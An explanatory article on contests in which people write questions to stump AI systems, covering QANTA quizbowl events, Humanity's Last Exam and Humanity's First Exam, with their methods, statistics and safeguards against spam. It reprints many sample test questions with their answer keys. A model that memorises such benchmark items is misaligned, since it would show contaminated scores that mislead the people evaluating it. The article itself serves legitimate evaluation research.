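# Contests in which people write questions to defeat AI systems, as a measure of AI progress

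## What these contests are and why they are held

In a question-writing contest, people write questions for AI systems to answer and earn points or money when the AI fails and suitable humans succeed. University researchers and AI companies have run such contests since at least 2018, mostly on general knowledge and academic subjects. They want to find out what current systems still get wrong and to get harder test questions than the ones those systems have already mastered.

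A stumping question is one that the AI system gets wrong. It is valid only if the official answer is right and people with suitable knowledge can reach it. The second condition is needed because anyone can stump an AI system by asking what they had for breakfast, but nobody else could answer that either, so the failure shows nothing about AI.

### One question, four roles

A contest needs a writer, a target model (the AI system the writer tries to defeat), human answerers and a referee. *Is your benchmark truly adversarial?* (Sung, Gor and colleagues, 2024) describes a contest from spring 2023 that had all four. One of its questions opens by asking for "the president of the country represented by the second letter in the acronym BRICS". BRICS is a bloc of states named after Brazil, Russia, India, China and South Africa, so the second letter stands for Russia, and the official answer is Vladimir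 Putin.

Writers in this contest started from the Wikipedia page of their intended answer. As they typed a question, the editor showed how several question-answering systems responded to it. Two of these were small language models, DistilBERT and T5, which were considered comparatively strong at the time; others retrieved Wikipedia passages that seemed to match the question. If the intended answer ranked first, the writer had not yet succeeded and could rephrase the question. The contest brought in 399 questions, and an expert editor corrected some and removed others. Eight teams of three or four trivia experts then played against AI systems in eight tournaments of 30 questions each. The teams could object to questions they considered badly posed, and 182 questions remained after their objections.

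On the BRICS question, the human answer was "Putin". GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model in 2023, answered "Russia". It had apparently identified the country from the letter but had not gone on to name its president. GPT-4 was not among the systems in the writers' editor. Sung and colleagues tested it and nine other models to see how well the questions worked against systems the writers had not targeted.

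One right answer from a person and one wrong answer from a model are weak evidence, though. Sung and colleagues used all the answers they had gathered to estimate the question's human–model margin, the probability that a skilled human answers correctly minus the probability that a skilled model does. The margin was 0.19, so if skilled people got the question right nine times in ten, skilled models would still get it right about seven times in ten. Sung and colleagues also give an example from FM2, an older set of true-or-false claims: "Aram Khachaturian had Russian roots." The official answer is false. As in the Putin case, the human answered correctly and GPT-4 did not, but the estimated margin is −0.01, so people had no advantage across all the answers.

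Organisers write an *answer key*, the answer they treat as right, and every claim that a model failed depends on it. "What is a capital of Georgia?" has two good answers, Atlanta and Tbilisi, so a key with only one of them can mark a correct reply wrong. A misspelled key can do the same. Sung and colleagues print the key to a question about the director of the highest-grossing film as "James Cameroon", and a strict comparison would mark GPT-4's "James Cameron" wrong. They also found that paid online workers often wrote ambiguous questions, such as one about who led the final siege of Constantinople (there was more than one siege, and more than one leader), so they recruited experienced trivia writers and had editors check their work.

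### Why not reuse an old test?

Most AI testing relies on a *fixed benchmark*, a set of test questions that stays the same while models change. A well-known example is MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering dozens of school, university and professional subjects. Fixed benchmarks are cheap to run, and because the questions do not change, a score from this year is at least roughly comparable with one from two years ago. Organisers of question-writing contests give up some of that comparability.

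One reason for holding these contests is *saturation*, which occurs when the best models score so high on a benchmark that it no longer separates them. *Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of MMLU, on which language models had passed 90%.

A model can also get an undeserved high score through *contamination*, the presence of test questions or their answers in its training data. Developers train language models on a large part of the public internet, where researchers publish benchmarks. If the BRICS question and its answer end up in a later model's training text, that model can produce "Putin" without working out which country the R stands for. It is hard to tell from outside whether a model has worked out an answer or seen it before. When the FM2 claims stopped being hard for models, Sung and colleagues could not determine whether the cause was better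 fact-checking or similar questions in the training data.

A system *overfits to a benchmark* when it raises its score by adapting to that particular test and the gain does not carry over to new questions of the same kind. *Evaluating Machine Intelligence with Question Answering* (Rodriguez, 2021) gives an example from the public ranking for SQuAD, a reading test with questions about paragraphs from Wikipedia. Rodriguez identified the questions that did least to separate strong systems from weak ones. Such questions tend to have faulty answer keys, and a system that merely reads well should lose points where the key is wrong. The questions were difficult for every system he examined except one, which he classed as overfit.

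Even models that neither saw the test nor adapted to it can get the answers in a way its designers did not intend. According to *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026), standard sets such as SQuAD often saturate because models exploit superficial patterns. Evidence of this goes back to 2017, when researchers added a distracting sentence with overlapping keywords to each passage and reading systems did much worse. Rodriguez saw similar behavior in quiz systems, which beat accomplished trivia players but relied on brittle pattern matching. For instance, a neural network answered "United States" to a question whose answer was Spain but which contained many words usually associated with the United States.

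A skilled person who sees a model make an error can write ten more questions that exploit the same weakness. This is the idea behind a *model in the loop*, where the writer sees the target model's answer while writing and can revise the question. A writer might, for example, replace a famous phrase with a description of it and see whether the model's guess changes. Rodriguez set the standard that such questions should not be answerable by clever pattern matching alone and should be no harder for people.

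New questions also start out free of the most direct kind of contamination, since nobody can have trained a model on a question that did not exist. This advantage ends once organisers publish the questions, because the collection then becomes a fixed benchmark with all the problems above. Sung and colleagues warn that a question that was hard for a model in 2020 can be trivial five years later. A contest of this kind is also harder to run than a benchmark, because it needs experts to answer the questions as well as a computer and an answer key. Sung and colleagues list this dependence on experts among the limitations of their method.

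### Wrong answers and harmful answers

Researchers call questions written to defeat AI systems "adversarial", but they also use the word for work with quite different aims. Sung and colleagues distinguish between the harmful, unsafe and incorrect outputs that adversarial test sets draw from models. Question-writing contests deal with incorrect outputs.

These contests differ from red-teaming, a better-known activity in which testers try to make a model produce material that its developer wants it to withhold, such as instructions for building a weapon. Red-teamers test whether the model will produce the material, which it may well be able to do. A question-writing contest tests whether the model can answer harmless questions that it has no reason to refuse. A model that is very hard to stump may therefore still be easy to talk into producing something dangerous, and the reverse is also true.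 The contests also need a panel of humans to attempt the same questions, while red-teaming requires no such comparison.

Contests also differ from automated attacks, in which a program gradually alters an input until the model makes a mistake. Such attacks find real errors, but often on inputs that no person would type. Sung and colleagues said they wanted to exclude pathological cases whose only merit is breaking models.

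### Turing's questioner and Watson's clues

In 1950, before AI was a field, the mathematician Alan Turing proposed testing a machine by having a person question it. He began with what he called the imitation game, in which an interrogator exchanges typed messages with a hidden man and woman and tries to work out which is which, while the man lies. Turing then replaced the man with a computer. He thought questioning was a general enough test of intelligence because an interrogator can ask about anything, whereas a machine that plays chess may be able to do nothing else.

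Jordan Boyd-Graber's textbook *Questioning Artificial Intelligence* says that Turing's test needs a skilled interrogator, an unrestricted domain, and players who know that they are playing. He uses these requirements to reject claims that several machines passed. Psychiatrists could not tell PARRY, a program that imitated a paranoid patient, from real patients, but doctors do not ask patients the probing questions that might have exposed it. The Loebner Prize, a 1990s competition that claimed to put Turing's test into practice, told its judges not to ask tricky questions. In both cases the test was easier for the machine because the questioners were not free to ask hard questions.

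Boyd-Graber also describes the computer scientist Stuart Shieber's argument that a language has too many possible sentences for a machine to plausibly get through, say, 300 turns with a skilled questioner by using a memorised list of replies. This argument supports using fresh questions, but it applies only weakly to question-writing contests, where a model usually faces one question at a time and the writer cannot follow up after submitting it. The purpose also differs, since Turing's interrogator wanted to identify the machine, while a contest writer already knows which answer came from the machine and wants it to be wrong.

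In 2011 the possibility of hostile questions led to a practical dispute. IBM had built Watson, a question-answering system, to play the American quiz show *Jeopardy!* against Ken Jennings and Brad Rutter, two of its most successful champions. A *Jeopardy!* clue is an often convoluted statement, and the player has to work out what is being asked. *Time Capsule of Testable Human Knowledge* (2026) describes how much of Watson's engineering went into that step, with separate components for the type of question, the grammar of the clue, and puns, any of which could fail on a given clue.

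IBM's staff worried repeatedly that the writers of Jeopardy! would exploit Watson's weaknesses, which would have turned the game into a kind of Turing test. To prevent this, a third party picked the clues at random from shows that had been written but never aired. Watson won the $1 million first prize.

The journalist Stephen Baker, who had followed the Watson project for a book, pointed out in the Los Angeles Times (2011) that the writers could easily have made the game harder for Watson by dropping the plain factual clues that suited it and relying more on judgment, innuendo and everyday experience. One clue that confused Watson was "Look in this direction and you'll see the wainscoting." Wainscoting is panelling on the lower part of a wall, so the answer is "down".

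IBM's precaution was reasonable for a match meant to show how well a machine plays the ordinary game, but we can learn little from Watson's victory about how it would have done against writers trying to defeat it. People who run question-writing contests deliberately bring in such writers. The University of Maryland's *Seeing How Computers “Think” Helps Humans Stump Machines*, an announcement of questions written for this purpose, starts from Watson's win. Machines' weaknesses also change over time. *Time Capsule of Testable Human Knowledge* argues that language understanding, the hard part in 2011, is the part of the problem that the field has since solved most thoroughly, so convoluted clues are now much less effective.

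### The three main cases

QANTA is a University of Maryland project, led by Boyd-Graber and including researchers from UC Berkeley, that sets question-answering systems against expert quiz players. Its system debuted in 2015. According to *Competitions*, the project's own history, its contest to write questions that stump computers took place in June 2018. QANTA has also announced a 2026 contest with questions that combine text and images, though as of June it had set no dates.

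The Center for AI Safety, an American research non-profit, and the data company Scale AI issued the open call for questions for Humanity's Last Exam in 2024. Phan and colleagues first posted their paper on the exam in January 2025. The exam now has 2,500 questions.

Humanity's First Exam is a set of everyday questions from Google DeepMind. *We're launching Humanity's First Exam and a Kaggle hackathon* invited the public to add questions that current models still get wrong, through a three-week contest on Kaggle, Google's data-science competition platform. The contest is open until 15 December 2026.

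The organisers of all three contests ask people to find questions that defeat an AI system. What does it measure when people succeed, or when they try and no longer can?

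## How people write questions that AI systems get wrong

Writers in these contests pick an answer, write clues that should lead a knowledgeable person to it, and then revise the clues until an AI system no longer answers correctly. University of Maryland researchers developed the method using quizbowl, a team quiz for American schools and universities in which a moderator reads out a paragraph of clues and players buzz in as soon as they know the answer.

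### From an answer to a stumping question

In 2018 and 2023 the organisers normally limited writers to answers that had already come up three times in mainstream quizbowl tournaments. According to QANTA's *Adversarial Writing FAQ*, the organisers wanted computers to fail because they had misunderstood the question, and a computer may fail on an obscure answer because it lacks data. A writer who wanted to ask about William W. Belknap could instead make President Grant the answer and write clues about Grant's cabinet, which included Belknap.

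*Human-Computer Question Answering Competition at UMD*, the University of Maryland's page for a December 2018 event, advises writers to draft a question in any editor, paste it into the contest software, and revise it until at least the first clue is no longer trivial for the baseline system.

*Trick Me If You Can* (Wallace, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2018) describes the software and gives an example of one writer using it. As the writer types, the software shows the system's five best guesses and highlights the words that most influenced the top guess. If the top guess is right, the software also shows where in the question the system first guessed correctly.

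In one example, the writer chose Johannes Brahms as the answer and began with a clue saying that Karl Ferdinand Pohl had shown this composer the pieces behind his *Variations on a Theme by Haydn*. The system answered correctly almost at once. Pohl's name appears on Brahms's Wikipedia page, so the writer replaced it with a description of him as the archivist of the Vienna Musikverein, and the system guessed Chopin. When the writer added a sentence containing the title of the *Variations*, the system got Brahms again. Changing the title to the original German, *Variationen über ein Thema von Haydn*, fooled it a second time. The writer worked through the remaining clues in the same way.

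To choose which words to highlight for a neural network, Wallace and colleagues estimated how much the probability of its guess would fall if a word disappeared. They used an approximation that is quick to compute. The network represents each word i as a list of numbers, the vector vᵢ, and the importance of the word is

∂f/∂vᵢ · vᵢ

where f is the network's output for its guess. The first factor measures how sensitive the output is to small changes in the word's numbers, and the product estimates the effect of replacing them all with zeros. For the other target, a search-based system, the search engine supplied its own scores for matching words.

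Several writers said in interviews that the software helped them most by exposing stock clues, which question writers use over and over. One writer, in a question about the Congress of Vienna, mentioned Kraków becoming a free city and did not realise this was a stock clue until the model recognised it immediately.

The highlighting did not always help writers stump the network. One writer kept replacing the highlighted words in a question about the American politician Huey Long, but the network kept answering "Huey Long". The writer gave up and submitted the question anyway, which the rules allowed.

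### Why the clues run from hard to easy

Most quizbowl questions are *pyramidal*, meaning that their clues run from hardest to easiest, so players who answer correctly earlier show more knowledge. A question about the opera *Madama Butterfly*, for instance, starts with the aria "Un Bel Di" and ends by naming Puccini and the heroine, Cio-Cio San. Wallace and colleagues point out that if a question about Paris opened with "this capital of France", it would only test who reacts fastest.

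Pyramidal questions are useful for testing AI because organisers can record a model's guess after every word, whereas a one-sentence question gives them only a single right or wrong answer. If a model guesses wrong through the first three clues and right after the fourth, for example, organisers can narrow down what it was missing. The University of Maryland organisers argued in 2018 that single-clue tests need many more questions to tell good systems apart, and that one good pyramidal question is easier to write than five good single-clue questions on five topics.

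A clue can be hard for people but easy for a computer. Few people memorise every aria by a composer, but the simple system that Wallace and colleagues tried needed only "Un Bel Di" to identify *Madama Butterfly*. The word "martensite" appeared only in questions about steel, so a system could answer "steel" from that word alone. Models did well in the first half of each ordinary question, while people's accuracy rose quickly in the second half.

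The writer of a pyramidal question has to find early clues that help people but not the model. The last clue usually gives the answer away to both, so a model that "fails" often just needs more clues and may well be right by the end.

Liu (2024), in *A novel interface for adversarial trivia question-writing*, tested question-writing software with ten new questions. The built-in system answered all ten correctly by the end. The opening sentence misled it on only two, including one about Istanbul, where it guessed New York City. The trial also exposed a flaw in the measurement. After the system answered correctly on the clue Liu had just typed, it often reanalysed the text as more clues followed and moved its first correct answer to a later point.

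### The 2018 experiment

Wallace and colleagues wanted human writers because programs did this job badly. When they tried a neural paraphrasing program on 200 short quizbowl sentences, only six of the results kept all the original information.

"Trick Me If You Can" presents 1,213 questions by 115 writers, mainly from the quizbowl community. In the first round, they wrote against a search-based system, which looks for overlap between the question and its stored text. In the second, they wrote against either that system or a recurrent neural network, which reads the words in order. In total, they aimed 807 questions at the search system and 406 at the network.

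The researchers also tested a third system that the writers never saw, a deep averaging network, which averages the vectors of all the words in a question. Its accuracy on complete questions fell from 54.1% on ordinary questions to 32.4% on those from the first round. The search system and the recurrent network also did significantly worse on the first-round questions. In the first quarter of a question, all three systems were right only about 10% of the time, whether or not the question was an ordinary one. The gap in accuracy appeared in the middle third, where quizbowl players most often buzz.

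In 2018, questions written to fool the search system also fooled the neural networks, but questions written to fool the recurrent network had little effect on the search system. The recurrent network was sensitive to phrasing and easily disrupted. For example, it could identify Tiananmen Square from a clue about the *World Economic Herald*, but it stopped buzzing on that clue after a writer added a joke clue about "the history of shaving" (a nickname for a poster of Communist leaders from the bearded Marx to the clean-shaven Mao). Unfamiliar clues like this mostly did not affect the search system.

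These results would mean little if the questions had also become harder for people, so the researchers mixed 60 of them with 60 questions from a high school national championship and read them to intermediate and expert players. The players got 89.7% of the new questions right, compared with 84.2% of the championship questions, a difference that could easily be chance (p = 0.16). They also buzzed earlier on the new questions, with 41.6% of the question left instead of 28.3%, a statistically significant difference. The 60 new questions were only about a twentieth of the collection, although all the questions in it had gone through the same screening.

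Live matches between humans and computers also tested these questions. In 2017, a system built by the company Studio Ousia, then the best computer quizbowl player, beat a team of experts 475–200 on ordinary questions. It lost 300–30 to a team of comparable strength on 40 questions written to defeat the search system. At a larger event, seven human teams, ranging from high school players to *Jeopardy!* champions, played computers on more than 400 questions written to defeat the recurrent network. The humans won every match, though some of the weaker teams had close games.

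The researchers then checked whether the models failed for mundane reasons. The models had an average of 14.9 training examples for each answer, not far below the 16.9 for ordinary questions. The new questions shared no fewer words with the training questions than ordinary questions did. They did share fewer names, especially when writers had aimed them at the search system, which fits the Brahms example, where the writer removed Pohl's name.

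To find out what else had changed, Wallace and colleagues went through the editing history of 100 questions and sorted the questions into six kinds. Some questions fit more than one kind, so the shares add up to more than 100%. The example of a paraphrase comes from the University of Maryland announcement of the study.

| What the writer did | Share | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Paraphrased a familiar clue | 38% | "Leap from a precipice" instead of "jump from a cliff" |
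| Added a clue the models had never seen | 26% | A critic's praise for the accurate price of eggs in the play *The Little Foxes* |
| Required several steps | 25% | The man whose memorial was the site of the "I Have a Dream" speech. Answer: Abraham Lincoln. Model: Martin Luther King Jr. |
| Combined clues the models had seen separately | 15% | The brother of Tenskwatawa who died at the Battle of the Thames. Answer: Tecumseh. Model: Battle of Tippecanoe |
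| Suggested the wrong type of answer | 7% | A president, introduced through his appearance in the film *Contact*. Answer: Bill Clinton. Model: Don Cheadle |
| Required logic or arithmetic | 5% | 150 more than the number of Spartans at Thermopylae. Answer: 450. Model: Battle of Thermopylae |

Paraphrase is the most common of these techniques, and its effectiveness depends the most on the technology of the time. A system that matches words fails when the words change, but a modern language model has seen both wordings. Sung and colleagues found that by 2024 the 2018 questions had lost much of the advantage they gave humans.

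### The 2023 contest and its weak sparring partners

*How the Advent of Ubiquitous Large Language Models both Stymie and Turbocharge* (Sung, Mondal and Boyd-Graber, 2024) is an early account of the spring 2023 contest, which produced the BRICS question. This time the organisers asked for short questions instead of pyramidal paragraphs, because people are more likely to ask short ones in real life.

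According to this account, twelve teams wrote the 399 questions, while the later paper by Sung and colleagues mentions five expert writers. In sets by trivia experts, 57% of the questions were acceptable, compared with 38% in sets by college students. The analysis in the early account covers 184 edited questions, while the final collection has 182.

Sung and colleagues sorted the 184 by how difficult they were for people and for machines:

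| Whom the question stumped | Share | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Only machines | 39% | The islands that a German admiral in Russian service named after an English captain, rather than after the librettist of *HMS Pinafore* or the announcer of *Jeopardy!* (Gilbert Islands) |
| Machines and humans | 36% | The colour Real Madrid wore in the 2017 Champions League final (purple) |
| Only humans | 13% | An early Adidas Yeezy Boost 350 shoe with a space-themed name (Moonrock) |
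| Neither | 11% | The famous artwork in France also known as *La Gioconda* (*Mona Lisa*) |

These shares rest on estimated difficulty, so a question that "stumped only machines" may also have stumped some people. In the later paper, people got the Gilbert Islands question right a third of the time and models a tenth of the time. The writers' results also look worse in the raw counts. Ninety questions stumped every machine and only some of the human teams, but another 73 stumped everyone. Some of those 73 may be good questions that were too hard for these particular players, but none of them is evidence that people can do something AI cannot until a suitable person answers it.

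The four machines were ChatGPT and three systems from the writing software: DistilBERT, T5 and DPR, a Wikipedia retrieval system. The writers had therefore already been revising their questions to beat three of the four. ChatGPT was too slow for the software, and a leaderboard showed writers whether their questions had stumped it only after they had finished, though the rules let them try questions on ChatGPT themselves.

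The software marked a question "Fooled This Machine" when the intended answer did not come up. DPR was fooled by 97% of the questions, but ChatGPT, the stronger model, answered about a third of those correctly. A writer who took the label to mean that a question would also fool ChatGPT would have been wrong about that often. One such question described a surrealist painting that people had linked to a theory of space-time but that was inspired by a cheese melting in the sun. DPR answered with a painting by Seurat, while ChatGPT correctly named Dalí's *The Persistence of Memory*.

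The opposite error, in which the software would have told a writer to revise a question that already stumped ChatGPT, was rare. For example, when asked which actor had stood up for his wife with a slap at an awards show, DPR found the passage about Will Smith, but ChatGPT answered "Brad Pitt". ChatGPT corrected its answer when the researchers gave it the retrieved passage, so it probably failed because it lacked recent information.

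Sung and colleagues found that 65% of questions stumped both DPR and ChatGPT, and they take this as a sign that writing questions against retrieval systems also helps against stronger models. They may be right, but they had no comparable questions from writers without the feedback, and a label that applies to nearly every question gives writers little information. Their figures for ChatGPT are also inconsistent. The text gives its accuracy as 40% and the breakdown adds up to 34%, but according to the raw counts, machines correctly answered at most 21 of the 184 questions between them. The one-in-three error rate is therefore a rough guide at best.

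### Tactics that worked

Sung and colleagues labelled each of the 182 final questions by its main tactic. Combining familiar clues was the main tactic in 57 questions and requiring several steps of reasoning in 50, together 59% of the total.

One question combines clues about a 1973 children's novel in which a schoolboy loses a gross dare and a 1521 religious edict whose similar title comes from an old European city. The novel is *How to Eat Fried Worms*, the edict is the Edict of Worms, and the answer is Worms, Germany. Neither fact is especially obscure, but answering is hard because it requires using a word from one to find the other. The question was among the best at separating strong answerers from weak ones.

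Liu shows how to turn a plain clue into one with several steps. The plain clue is that a man wrote the music for the opera *The Tender Land*. The new clue is that James Agee's book on Southern sharecroppers inspired a 1954 opera by this man. The answerer now has to identify the book, connect it with the opera and then name the composer, Aaron Copland.

Other questions depend on an unstated association. One asks which play you get if you "take away four from a group including Barnard and Smith". Barnard and Smith are two of the Seven Sisters, historically women's colleges in the United States. Seven minus four is three, so the play is Chekhov's *Three Sisters*. Sung and colleagues class this tactic as commonsense knowledge. In their analysis, it was among the features that contributed most to AdvScore, their measure of how well a question favours skilled humans over models. But only eight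 of the 182 questions used it, and the Seven Sisters question arguably requires knowledge of colleges and subtraction more than common sense.

A decoy clue points towards a wrong answer that is close to the right one. QANTA's *2025 Competition Results* describe a question about a rapper with clues that suggested Nas, Kanye West, Machiavelli and aliases of Tupac Shakur. Strong players followed the whole chain of clues to the intended rapper, but AI systems often answered from an early association and gave a wrong answer with high confidence. The tactic resembles the Bill Clinton question from 2018, in which a film appearance led the model towards actors, but these decoys are plausible answers of the right type.

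AI systems confidently gave Liszt or Chopin as the answer to a question about rhythms and themes in works by Clara Schumann, while the human players often waited for more clues.

Clues can also combine words with images. Another 2025 question, whose answer was "apple", drew on René Magritte's paintings, with the phrase "This is not …" and references to bowler hats. Magritte is best known for a picture of a pipe with the words "This is not a pipe", but he did the same with an apple, and he also painted a man in a bowler hat with an apple in front of his face. Human players often got the answer about halfway through the question, while several AI systems gave wrong answers such as "skull". QANTA calls this question multimodal, though it bills its 2026 contest as the first computer quizbowl contest to combine text and images.

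QANTA's *What’s a Pyramidal Adversarial Question* advises writers to use images that the answerer needs. A recognisable photo of George Romney adds nothing to a question asking for his religion, because the text alone is enough. The paper suggests instead showing Romney at a march and writing clues that require the answerer to work out which event it was. It also recommends cropping, redrawing or otherwise altering famous images, because models may have seen the originals in training.

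QANTA's guide says that neither the text nor the image in a question should be enough on its own. This is hard to reconcile with the pyramidal format, because QANTA's 2026 instructions say that players should be able to solve the text clues that come before an image without seeing it. A model with enough knowledge could then answer early without using the image.

### Hard for the wrong reason

Editing a question until a model fails can introduce errors into the question. In one successful edit from *Trick Me If You Can*, a writer removed the words "ellipse" and "parabola" from a question about conic sections and added a phrase about a solid "whose area is given by one-third Pi r squared times height". The system switched from the right answer to "sphere", but the new clue was false because that formula gives the volume of a cone, not its area.

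Most faults are less subtle. Sung and colleagues asked annotators to look for these:

- **Several defensible answers.** "What is the color of Flamingo's feathers?" could be pink or white, depending on the bird's age.
- **Subjective wording.** A question about Columbus's "most famous" ship has no settled answer. Asking which of his ships supplied the timber for the fort of La Navidad fixes the problem.
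- **False statements.** One writer described Lydia Tár as the title character of a 2024 Best Picture nominee at a time when nobody knew the 2024 nominees.
- **Too little information.** One question asked for a song from 1987 with a line that rhymes with "ketchup".

If questions are judged only by difficulty, faulty ones can look excellent. The second-hardest question in the 2023 analysis asked for a substance that can burn you as a gas, makes you vomit in high doses and is the main component of acid rain by weight. The answer is water, but annotators marked the question down because many substances fit the first clues.

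QANTA also warns about questions with vague scope, such as "Where is X?", for which a city, a region and a country may all be correct. Another problem it identifies is leaving it unclear whether the answer is a person, a place or something else. Dates are risky because people remember few of them, so a question about a date is more likely to stump the humans.

False premises do mislead models, and other researchers use them on purpose. *AdversaRiskQA* (2026) includes a prompt that states as common knowledge that the first successful human organ transplant was a heart, and then asks who performed the first successful heart transplant. (The first organ transplanted was a kidney.) A model that names the heart surgeon has answered the question without correcting the false statement. Whether a model corrects its user is worth testing, but separately from whether it can answer the question. In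 a question-writing contest, the answer key would have to either accept or reject the surgeon's name alone, and the human players would have to guess which.

When the editors of the 2023 contest repaired such faults, a question could become easier for computers, and that was the writer's bad luck.

### Which tactics still work?

The 2025 examples suggest that decoys, detailed musical description and combinations of words and pictures could still defeat AI systems in June 2025. The question sets that did best against the AI systems included one on music and one on spatial reasoning. However, QANTA picked these examples because they had worked, and it doesn't say how many systems failed. Contestants had built the systems, and newer models have come out since.

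More recent evidence suggests that people's advantage over computers is shrinking. Carroll (2026), in *Can AI and People Play Nice?*, writes that computers are "catching up" even on questions that experts write to exploit their weaknesses. In one of Boyd-Graber's studies, his system answered 70% of a recent set of quizbowl questions correctly, while the humans answered about 55%.

Boyd-Graber still has his students write questions to defeat AI systems. Some use events too recent for the training data, such as the title of a book that came out last week. These questions are easy to write, but they are a weak test of a system with web search because, as the Will Smith question showed, a model can recover once it has the right passage. Other students leave parts of the question unstated, so the system has to connect the pieces with common sense and logic, which is closer to the Seven Sisters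 question.

Models do not seem very good at finding such weaknesses in each other. In *Evaluating from Benign to Dynamic Adversarial* (2025), researchers told models to stump one another with questions of any kind. The models mostly wrote questions about factual knowledge, which barely distinguished the best models from one another. In its 2026 instructions, QANTA instead asks human writers for clues that need reasoning, visual interpretation or cultural knowledge.

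## Who may enter and how spam is kept out

An open call for questions, like those for Humanity's Last Exam and Humanity's First Exam, reaches people the organisers would never have thought to invite. But prizes and co-authorships also attract careless entries, which may take a minute to write and much longer to judge.

### Threats and safeguards

The most obvious way to spam a contest is to send hundreds of weak questions in the hope that one gets through. QANTA's *2024 Competition* made this harder by requiring writers to register and submit questions in sets of ten, with a limit of six sets. Each question had to be 575 to 625 characters long, so even the smallest entry ran to nearly 6,000 characters. A drawback of the ten-question minimum is that a person with one brilliant question cannot enter.

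A cap on entries gives people a reason to open a second account. QANTA's 2026 rules require writers to submit under a single account, but this is easy to get around with a second email address. Humanity's Last Exam required every contributor to give a name and an institutional affiliation, for accountability, according to *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities* (2026), the version of its paper published in *Nature*. The requirement does not seem to have shut out people without an institution, since the paper lists many contributors as "Independent Researcher".

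Duplicate questions waste review time even when everyone is honest. In QANTA's *2023 Human vs. Computer Open*, every answer had to match the title of a Wikipedia page. This rule makes computers' answers easier to mark and lets organisers sort entries by answer to find overlaps. But it rules out any answer without its own page, which would exclude most calculations. Duplicates are harder to avoid in Humanity's First Exam, because Google keeps 432 of the 544 prompts private, according to Rojas (2026), in *Google DeepMind launches Humanity's First Exam to test AI reliability*. Only Google can therefore check whether a new entry repeats one of them.

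Copied questions are a poor test because both the models and the human players may have seen them before. QANTA required unpublished questions in 2023, 2024 and 2026, but somebody still has to find the copies. For Humanity's Last Exam, Phan and colleagues used AI models with web search to help find them. They flagged each question that a model answered correctly with search but incorrectly without it. A person then had to check every flagged question to see whether its answer was easy to find online. This method also catches original questions with searchable answers, and it would probably miss a question copied from a printed textbook.

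Writers can also collude with the people who build the AI systems. QANTA runs a contest for question-answering systems alongside the one for writers, and a builder who learned the questions in advance could store the answers. QANTA therefore banned contact between writers and builders in 2023 and 2026, and in 2024 it told writers not to share information about their questions with builders. In 2023 it also set the same deadline for questions and systems, three days before the tournament, so builders could not use questions they obtained after that. A ban on contact is hard to enforce, and it separates writers from the people who know most about where the systems are weak.

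### Rewording until the model slips

A writer can also defeat a model by persistence alone. Suppose a model answers each wording of a question correctly 97% of the time, and a writer tries 50 wordings. If the errors are independent, the probability that the model gets at least one wrong is

1 − 0.97⁵⁰ ≈ 0.78

If a model answers a question correctly 97 times out of 100 however it is worded, a writer who tries ten wordings has a 26% chance of getting at least one wrong answer. The chance passes one half at the 23rd wording. The writer can then submit the wording the model got wrong, and it will look like a stumping question even though the model would still get it right 97 times out of 100.

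An error rate of 3% is realistic for easy questions. Rojas reports that the five best models on Humanity's First Exam were right 96% to 98% of the time on a single try. Those are averages, and errors probably cluster on some questions. If half the questions had an error rate of 6% and the other half had none, the average would still be 3%, but 50 wordings would produce a failure on only about 48% of the questions. Tiny changes of wording also tend to get the same answer, so a lucky failure is less likely than the formula suggests. However, a writer who learns from each answer will find a failure more often than the formula predicts.

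Organisers could limit the number of attempts. If the model has a 3% error rate, a limit of five tries reduces the chance that it fails at least once to 14%. But honest writers need attempts too. The writer of the Brahms question in 2018 developed it by changing clues and watching how the model responded, which is the purpose of having a model in the loop. A limit is also easy to evade, because a writer with a subscription to the same model can rehearse elsewhere. Neither the Center for AI Safety's *Competition Terms* for Humanity's Last Exam nor QANTA's rules for 2023, 2024 and 2026 include such a limit.

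Requiring several models to fail at once helps a lot with easy questions. If six models each have a 3% error rate and their errors are independent, the chance that all six miss a given wording is less than one in a billion. The requirement helps much less with borderline questions. If each model has an even chance of answering correctly, all six miss a given wording 1.6% of the time, and a writer who tries 50 wordings has about a 54% chance of finding at least one that they all miss. Developers train their models on much of the same text, so the models probably share many errors, which would make all six more likely to fail together than these figures imply.

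A better safeguard is to run the submitted wording again without showing the writer the result. If a model gets a question wrong only 3% of the time, a chance failure would recur in only 3% of retests, while wording that reliably misleads the model would nearly always make it fail again. The retest requires one more answer from each model per submission, which is little work compared with a human review.

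An occasional failure can be a real finding for Humanity's First Exam, because Google wants to know whether models solve simple tasks, and slight variations of them, every time. A retest would still be useful, but to estimate how often the model fails.

### The Humanity's Last Exam call

Contributors to Humanity's Last Exam had to submit each question with an answer and a detailed explanation of the solution. The organisers wanted questions with one clear answer that a quick web search would not find. They accepted original work, unpublished research and non-trivial combinations of published information. They excluded open-ended or subjective questions and anything related to weapons of mass destruction.

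Before a question could go to human reviewers, it had to get past a set of the leading AI models of the time. Phan and colleagues used GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1 for questions with images, and added o1-mini and o1-preview for text-only questions. An economist who contributed a question recalls in *Writing Humanity’s Last Exam* that these models were harder to stump than the free ones he was used to. Often several of them got his question wrong but one got it right, which was enough to block it.

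The mathematician Cesare Ardito, one of Phan and colleagues' contributors, found that the models did much better on hard but popular topics than on slightly unusual ones. He eventually turned to modular representation theory, the small field of his PhD. The models, especially o1, still worked out many of the answers, but he found some questions he could submit. He also thought it pointless to send more than one question on the same topic, so he kept looking for new topics. This differs from rewording one question 50 times, because each new topic tests something else the model may not know.

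Multiple-choice questions needed a separate rule, since a model can pick the right option by luck. They made up 24% of the final exam, and each had at least five options. If six models guess at random among five options, all six will be wrong 26% of the time. A rule requiring every model to be wrong would therefore reject about three quarters of such questions. Phan and colleagues describe a looser rule that allowed one model to be right, under which 66% would pass.

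The organisers also describe the rule differently in *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities*, where a multiple-choice question passes if the models on average do worse than random guessing. The two versions can give different results. If one of four models correctly answers a five-option question with an image, the accuracy is 25%, above the 20% expected from guessing, so the question would pass the first version and fail the second. If one of six models answers correctly, the accuracy is about 17%, and the question would pass both.

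If a model reached the right answer by faulty reasoning, the organisers encouraged writers to change the question, for example by adding answer options. This makes sense when the model was lucky, but the writer decides whether the reasoning was faulty, and a writer who wants a question accepted has an incentive to decide that it was.

The *Nature* paper gives these counts:

| Stage | Number | Share of the previous stage |
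|---|---|---|
| Attempts | More than 70,000 | |
| Submissions that passed the model check | About 13,000 | 19% |
| Candidates after the first human review | 6,000 | 46% |
| Questions in the public exam | 2,500 | 42% |

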